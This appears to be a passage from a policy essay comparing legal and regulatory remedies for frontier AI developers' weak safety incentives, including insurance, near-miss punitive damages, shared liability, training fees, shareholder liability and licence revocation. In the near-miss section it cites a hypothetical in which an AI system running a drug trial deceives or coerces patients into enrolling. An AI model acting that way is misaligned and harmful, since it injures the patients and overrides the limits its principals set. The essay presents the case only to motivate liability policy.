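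Still, this does not make a dominant firm count all the harm from an accident. In the industry-wide backlash example, the combined company would lose the same $5.5 billion whether the accident killed ten people or a million, as long as the backlash cut its value by 20%. Larger profits also increase the reward for moving fast, as in Gan's model.

### When a developer passes liability on

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a developer that sells other businesses access to its AI, and explains when liability changes what the developer spends on safety. The model covers common errors, such as toxic language or bad advice, but not catastrophes.

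The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model, then negotiates a fee with each business customer. The customers can add their own safety training before competing for the public's business. Because the customers bear the cost of accidents, a safer model is worth more to them, and the developer can charge more for it.

A developer that makes its model safer receives only part of the gain. Suppose the improvement would cost $60 million and be worth $10 million to each of ten customers. If the developer can obtain only half of that $100 million through higher fees, it would lose $10 million, so it does nothing, even though the industry as a whole would have gained $40 million. The customers would be better off paying the developer more, but each one negotiates separately and prefers to leave the expense to the others.

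Competition generally leads the developer's customers to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because a company that makes its product safer takes business from its competitors. This extra spending helps make up for the developer's neglect, but each customer improves only its own product, whereas the developer could improve all of them at once.

Suppose lawmakers transfer some of the customers' existing liability to the developer. In the model, this changes neither safety spending nor anyone's profits. The developer raises its fees by the amount it expects to pay, and the customers accept the increase because their expected liability falls by the same amount.

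A new liability, added to what companies already pay, does change behaviour. Its effect depends on how much of the cost safety training can prevent. In a simplified version of the formula, safety spending rises and falls with

(profit margin − unavoidable accident costs) × avoidable accident costs

If the margin is 50, avoidable costs are 2 and there are no unavoidable costs, multiplying the margin left after unavoidable costs by the avoidable costs gives 100. If a new law adds 1 to the avoidable costs, the result rises to 150, so companies spend more on safety. If the law instead adds 10 to the unavoidable costs and only 0.1 to the avoidable ones, the result falls to 84. AI products are then less profitable, so companies sell fewer of them and gain less from making each one safer.

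The finding that transferring liability changes nothing doesn't apply to strangers who currently recover nothing, such as a fraud victim who can't collect from anyone. Making the developer compensate them would create a new cost rather than transfer an existing one. The developer would then save money by preventing the fraud, even if it had already raised its prices to cover the average cost of such claims.

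How much of the cost a developer can pass on to customers also depends on its competitors. If every developer faces the same new liability, all of them can charge more. But if only one developer has an accident and owes $20 billion, customers can buy from competitors that owe nothing, so that developer's owners will probably have to bear most of the loss. A developer without close competitors could recover more of the loss from customers, which would weaken the advantage of its greater ability to pay damages.

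## Ways to make developers bear more of the loss

A firm's owners may not bear the full loss from the harm it causes if victims fail to win damages, customers stay with the firm, or the bill exceeds everything the firm is worth. Most proposals for frontier AI address only one of these gaps, so a remedy that works well for one kind of accident can do nothing for another.

In the earlier calculation, a firm worth $500 billion could spend $2 billion on a measure that cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. In case B, where the accident hurt strangers, the measure was worth $0.6 billion to the firm and $4 billion to society. In case C, where the accident was a catastrophe that did $50 trillion of harm and ended the firm, it was worth $5 billion to the firm and $500 billion to society.

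### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A government can keep firms out of a dangerous business unless they have enough money or insurance to pay for an accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares the two rules. A minimum asset requirement excludes the firms that would take the least care. But it also excludes some firms whose activity would do more good than harm, and it gives those that qualify no new reason to be careful. The best minimum is therefore lower than the harm an accident could do.

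Insurance can also discourage people from taking up a dangerous activity. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to lose $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so they will go ahead only if the activity is worth more than that to them.

As in the earlier example, premiums reward care only if the insurer can see it. Otherwise, insurance tends to make people less careful. Paying the premium also leaves them with less to lose. Someone who starts with $100,000 and spends $10,000 on insurance has only $90,000 at stake. Shavell finds that requiring a minimum level of assets may be the better rule when insurers can't see how careful people are.

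A minimum-asset rule would change nothing in either case, because the $500 billion firm would meet any plausible minimum. Requiring it to buy $20 billion of insurance, Trout's upper estimate of what one company can get, would do little more. In case B, the firm can already pay the $40 billion that victims recover. Insurance would replace half of that payment with a premium. The measure would still be worth $0.6 billion, or $0.4 billion if the insurer can't observe the measure. In case C, the owners would still lose the firm, but the saving on premiums would raise the measure's value to $5.2 billion. Compulsory bonds worked well for the Texas oil producers in Boomhower's study, but those firms were small and had much less to lose.

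Trout proposes a narrower law, under which only the few leading developers would have to insure, for at least about $2 billion each, against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. They could not use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive would do little to correct its parent's overconfidence. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of that amount, but that the market would fail much above $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the government would make the insurance industry set up a joint pool.

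Insurance cover of $2 billion would add only $20 million to the value of the measure in case C, so the mutual would have to improve safety mainly in other ways. Developers could lend it engineers, and it could pay for research that none of them would fund alone. In the earlier example of five smaller companies, a discovery that cost $2 billion was worth only $1 billion to each. A mutual could pay for it by collecting $400 million from each company.

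Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, doubt that insurers can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, since cyber insurers have struggled with the same task. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, replies that insurers can refuse to cover developers that lack particular safeguards, and that even crude premiums that rise with the scale of a developer's operations would discourage it from deploying too much too quickly.

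A single insurer for the whole industry could also have an incentive to keep standards low. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a firm with common practice in its industry, so low standards could save the insurer money. Trout prefers strict liability partly for this reason.

Regulators could instead require developers to issue catastrophe bonds, as the AI Frontiers commentary suggests. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster happens. In return, the developer pays them a yearly charge, which would rise or fall with an independent safety score. According to the commentary, the market could reach $3–5 billion within years. At that size, the bonds would add at most $50 million to the value of the measure in case C.

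### Damages for near misses

No court can collect full damages after a catastrophe that ruins the firm or ends the legal system. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making developers pay earlier, when an AI system causes a small accident that could have been far worse. The developer would pay for the harm done, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining. Patients who fell ill could sue, and the developer would also pay punitive damages for releasing a system that might have done something much worse.

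*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages one victim would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is all the compensable harm expected from the developer's actions. EP measures how much precautions against the victim's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the injury would halve the risk, and 0.2 if halving the injury would cut the risk by a tenth. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

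If a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing the $50 trillion catastrophe, N is $5 billion. If its smaller accidents are expected to cause $100 million of harm, a victim who lost $10 million would receive $500 million in punitive damages when EP is average and $250 million when EP is half the average.

Critics worry that developers would suppress the warning signs by training a system to avoid small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the larger danger as it was. The formula partly prevents this. If the developer halves the smaller harms to $50 million, a victim who loses $10 million receives $1 billion instead, and the expected total is still $5 billion. But a developer that eliminated small accidents altogether would pay nothing. Weil also suggests that CT can be estimated mainly by adding up the harm the system has actually done. Under that method, a developer that halves its chance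 of having any accident also halves the punitive damages it can expect.

The limit on what owners can lose makes this problem worse in case C. Suppose the firm has a 10% chance of a warning accident and a 2% chance of the catastrophe, and the measure halves both. Punitive damages after a warning accident would be at least $1 trillion without the measure and $500 billion with it, so the owners would lose the whole firm either way. Cutting the risk of a warning accident by five percentage points is worth $25 billion to them, which raises the total value of the measure from $5 billion to $30 billion. But they would also pay $25 billion for a measure that halved the risk of a warning accident but not the risk of the catastrophe.

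Case B needs a different remedy, because the firm could pay for all the harm but its victims can recover only a tenth of it. Courts could multiply each award by ten to make up for the victims who never win. This is a more traditional use of punitive damages. The owners would then lose $420 billion, and the measure would be worth $4.2 billion to them.

Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that near-miss damages can't deter catastrophes that come without warning. American law is another obstacle. On the podcast AXRP, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains that courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their ratio to ordinary damages. In the example above, the ratio is 50 to 1.

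Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates would vary so much that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil thinks random errors matter little as long as juries don't consistently guess too high or too low. Such errors would have little effect on the average payment, but a developer also needs to know which precautions would reduce it.

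### Making other developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe, its competitors would have to cover the rest. The proposal is modelled on the state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails. Riskier developers would pay a larger share, and a formula would estimate their risk from computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

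The rule would change nothing in case B, because the firm can pay what it owes. In case C, if the firm had four rivals worth $500 billion each and their businesses survived, they could pay victims up to $2 trillion, or 4% of the harm. The firm that caused the catastrophe would still lose $500 billion and value the measure at $5 billion. But each rival would now also be willing to pay up to $5 billion to have the firm adopt it, so the measure would be worth $25 billion to the five firms together.

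Friedman hopes this common interest would lead developers to monitor one another, agree on safety standards and share tools for controlling AI, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. But developers guard their methods closely, and a competitor's inspectors could learn those methods while checking whether a model was safe.

Sharing damages among developers could also make each one less careful. Friedman's simplest answer is for rivals to pay only after the responsible firm has nothing left. He also considers having them pay sooner, in case the firm is close to an important safety discovery and its failure would do more damage. But if rivals paid all damages above $20 billion, the owners' loss in case B would fall from $60 billion to $40 billion.

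To offset this, Friedman suggests making the firm repay its rivals over time and charging riskier developers more. But computing power and revenue mainly reflect a developer's size, so buying the safety measure would not reduce its share. He also argues that the industry, rather than the public, would pay for any remaining carelessness, and that rivals would have more reason to watch each other. In case C, the public would still bear most of the cost.

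### A fee before each training run

Charging for a risk in advance avoids having to collect money after a disaster. Under Trout's scheme, the government would promise to cover catastrophic damage, and developers would pay a fee before training any model above a certain amount of computing power. A government agency would put a value on each possible disaster, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate its probability in a regular survey.

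The government could not check those estimates against events, because most of the disasters may never happen. Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1%, but the group predicted only 20% would. Those experts earn a bonus, and the other 70% do not, because the group expected 80% to give their answer.

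The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone with an unusual opinion therefore expects it to be more common than the group predicts. Experts then earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most other experts are honest too.

Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests surveying mostly independent experts and ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The government would also fine developers for collusion and reward whistleblowers.

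In case B, a fee that covered all the expected harm would fall by $4 billion if the firm adopted the measure. The firm would also save $0.2 billion in expected lost business, so the measure would be worth $4.2 billion to it. In case C, the fee would fall by $500 billion. But if the chance of the catastrophe started at 2%, the initial fee would be $1 trillion, twice what the firm is worth, and the firm could not train the model. That may be the right result for such a dangerous project, but it would depend heavily on the survey. The firm could afford to respond to smaller risks. For example, cutting the chance from 0.02% to 0.01% would reduce the fee from $10 billion to $5 billion.

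The American government once charged nuclear operators for a similar promise, but the fee was proportional to a plant's maximum power. As Trout points out, this gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favours a backstop for AI in which private insurers pay first and the government covers only the excess. It notes that the nuclear scheme has made the government a modest profit. This profit is weak evidence that the price was right, since no accident has yet been large enough to test it.

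Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a matching formula that favours projects with several contributors. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, the government would raise the total to $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

### Reaching shareholders' own wealth

Legislatures created limited liability and could remove it for harm to strangers. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) proposed that shareholders pay whatever damages for such harm their company can't, in proportion to the shares they own. If a company fell $10 billion short, an investor with 1% of its shares would owe $100 million, whether or not the other investors paid.

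American bank shareholders once faced a milder rule called double liability. From the 1860s to the 1930s, shareholders of a failed national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Many states applied the same rule to their own banks and others did not, so the two groups can be compared. In *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, Grossman (2001) found that banks under the rule generally took less risk, except in periods of widespread financial distress. This suggests that owners are more careful when they can lose more, although the rule protected depositors and other creditors rather than people who had no dealings with the bank.

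The face value of a modern technology company's shares is often a fraction of a cent, so a new law would have to base liability on their market value. If shareholders owed up to the value of their shares before the accident, the owners' loss in case C would double to $1 trillion, and the measure would be worth $10 billion. If liability were unlimited and the courts could reach another $5 trillion of shareholders' wealth, the measure would be worth $55 billion. Case B would not change, because the firm can already pay what the courts award.

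Unlimited liability would also stop companies from using subsidiaries to limit their losses. In the earlier example, moving dangerous work into a $20 billion subsidiary cut the value of the measure to $0.2 billion. With unlimited liability, the parent, as the subsidiary's shareholder, would again have its full $500 billion at stake.

Shareholders could try to avoid liability by selling their shares to people with little money. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when managers learned that large claims were likely. This would stop shareholders from avoiding liability through last-minute sales, but ownership could still shift gradually to investors whom the courts can't reach. A catastrophe might also destroy much of the shareholders' other wealth before anyone could claim it.

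### Putting the licence at risk

A regulator can take away a firm's future profits by withdrawing its licence, even if no customer leaves. A bank that fails loses its charter in a similar way. An AI regulator could revoke a developer's right to train or sell frontier models if the developer endangered third parties.

If the firm always lost its licence after the accident in case B, its owners would lose $500 billion instead of $60 billion, and the measure would be worth $5 billion to them. The firm would still buy the measure if it expected at least a 32% chance of losing its licence. A firm worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its share sale, would buy it if the chance was just 7%. Without the threat of losing its licence, tripling the firm's value only raised what it would pay to protect strangers from $0.6 billion to $1 billion.

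Revoking the licence after the catastrophe in case C would add nothing to the owners' loss, because they would already have lost everything. But a regulator can act before there is an accident. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering that the firm lacks the measure, and would then revoke its licence. Adopting the measure would save the owners an expected $50 billion, however rare the catastrophe is, on top of the $5 billion it was already worth to them.

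Such a large penalty could also make the firm waste money, since the owners would pay up to $50 billion for a useless measure if their licence required it. They would have more reason to hide problems from inspectors too. Lighter penalties for lesser failures would help with both problems. One model is California's six steps of closer supervision for PG&E, the last of which is loss of the licence.

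The threat also has to be believable. PG&E kept its licence after the Camp Fire, and a government that relied on a developer's models might hesitate to shut the developer down. The government could instead suspend only the most dangerous work, or force the developer to sell the business to a rival. A forced sale would keep the service running, but it would punish the owners only if the proceeds went to the victims or the state.

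### Safety rules for harms that payment can't deter

Making developers pay does not work for some harms. According to Weil, courts may struggle to collect from foreign developers, and officials respond more to politics than to the cost of damages. Developers also know that no one could make them pay after an accident that ended the legal system. A government can instead require precautions or forbid a model's release.

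*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models the choice between charging developers and controlling what they release. A developer can test an algorithm on a limited number of people before offering it to everyone. The test may reveal how much harm the algorithm does, but it can also cause harm. Developers in the model are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic each one is.

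Suppose each new user gains $100 from the algorithm. Society expects each user's access to cost everyone else $150, but the developer expects only $50. If the developer has to pay for harm after it happens, it expects to owe $50 per user and releases the algorithm. If it had to pay $150 per user in advance, it would not release the algorithm.

An advance charge doesn't work as well for the trial. An optimistic developer tests on too many people because it is more confident that the trial will lead to a profitable release. The regulator could correct the charge only if it knew the developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they were so that they could pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does better by limiting the size of the trial and then using the results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. If a release can't be reversed, the regulator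 has to decide at the start whether the expected benefits outweigh the harm.

A simpler version of the model, in which everyone agrees about the risks, adds limited liability by capping charges at the developer's sales revenue. Charges after the harm then fail for both the trial and the final release, because the developer ignores any damage above the cap. Advance charges work for the final release but not for the trial, while approval by the regulator works for both.

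In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) instead found that approval alone was not enough, and that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even with limited liability. In that model, the developer also chose how novel to make its algorithm, and approval at the end did not stop it from designing something too risky. The 2026 model starts with a finished algorithm. Approval may therefore be the best way to control releases, but it may not give developers enough reason to design safer systems.

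A safety rule also needs a penalty. If the law required the measure in case B, the firm would still gain $1.4 billion by ignoring it, because the measure costs $2 billion and is worth only $0.6 billion to the owners. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $2.8 billion to deter the firm, but the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million. The firm could easily pay the larger fine because it would owe it before an accident, while the business was still valuable.

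Regulators may not know which precautions to require. Friedman warns that rules become outdated, for example if they cover only models above a certain size and developers then find ways to make smaller models just as dangerous. Several American proposals would leave the technical judgments to private organisations, which would check whether developers meet goals the government sets.

In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that developers would choose and pay these organisations, as banks did with the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 crisis. He would give the job to insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. But he accepts that in a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and governments to keep monitoring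 the largest dangers themselves.

### Which remedies grow with the firm's profits

The table gives the value of the measure to the $500 billion firm under each remedy, using the assumptions above.

| Remedy | Case B (billions) | Case C (billions) | Stronger if the firm is worth more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 5 | Slightly in B, fully in C |
| Minimum assets | 0.6 | 5 | No |
| Insurance of $20 billion | 0.6 | 5.2 | No |
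| Near-miss damages | 0.6 | 30 | Yes, while damages exceed the firm's value |
| Shared residual liability | 0.6 | 5, plus 20 to rivals | Only if rivals are worth more |
| Advance fee | 4.2 | About 500, if the firm can pay the fee | No |
| Double shareholder liability | 0.6 | 10 | Yes |
| Unlimited shareholder liability | 0.6 | 55 | Little; depends on shareholders' other wealth |
| Licence revoked after an accident | 5 | 5 | Yes |
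| Licence revoked after a failed inspection (10% chance) | 51 | 55 | Yes |
| Safety rule | 0.6 plus the expected fine | 5 plus the expected fine | No, unless the fine rises with value |
| *Value to society* | *4* | *500* | |

High future profits strengthen the threat of revocation more than they strengthen the other remedies, because a developer that loses its licence loses those profits. The threat would do little to restrain a developer with no profitable future, but an advance fee or a safety rule could still restrain it. The remedies can also work against each other. A fee of $5 billion a year would reduce a developer's value by about $50 billion at a 10% interest rate, so its owners would have less to lose if the regulator revoked its licence.

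### What governments have done so far

By late 2026, governments had moved further on rules and inspections than on making developers pay. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, provides for supervised trials, and lets the European Commission ask developers to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models. The EU has revised its law on defective products to make claims easier, but it never adopted a separate AI Liability Directive (Tran, 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*).

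In 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, but Congress has not created them. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed private organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has passed a law that lets the state approve up to five such organisations in a pilot scheme, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

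As Weil describes them, none of these measures requires insurance, though he thinks a simple amendment could add that requirement to the FRONTIER Act. Near-miss damages, shared residual liability and Trout's advance fee are still researchers' proposals.

SB 813, a failed California bill, would have reduced what developers stand to lose by protecting them from lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards. If that protection had covered all the damages in case B, the owners' loss would have fallen from $60 billion to $20 billion, and the measure would have been worth only $0.2 billion to them. Strangers would then have had to rely on the private organisation to require the measure.
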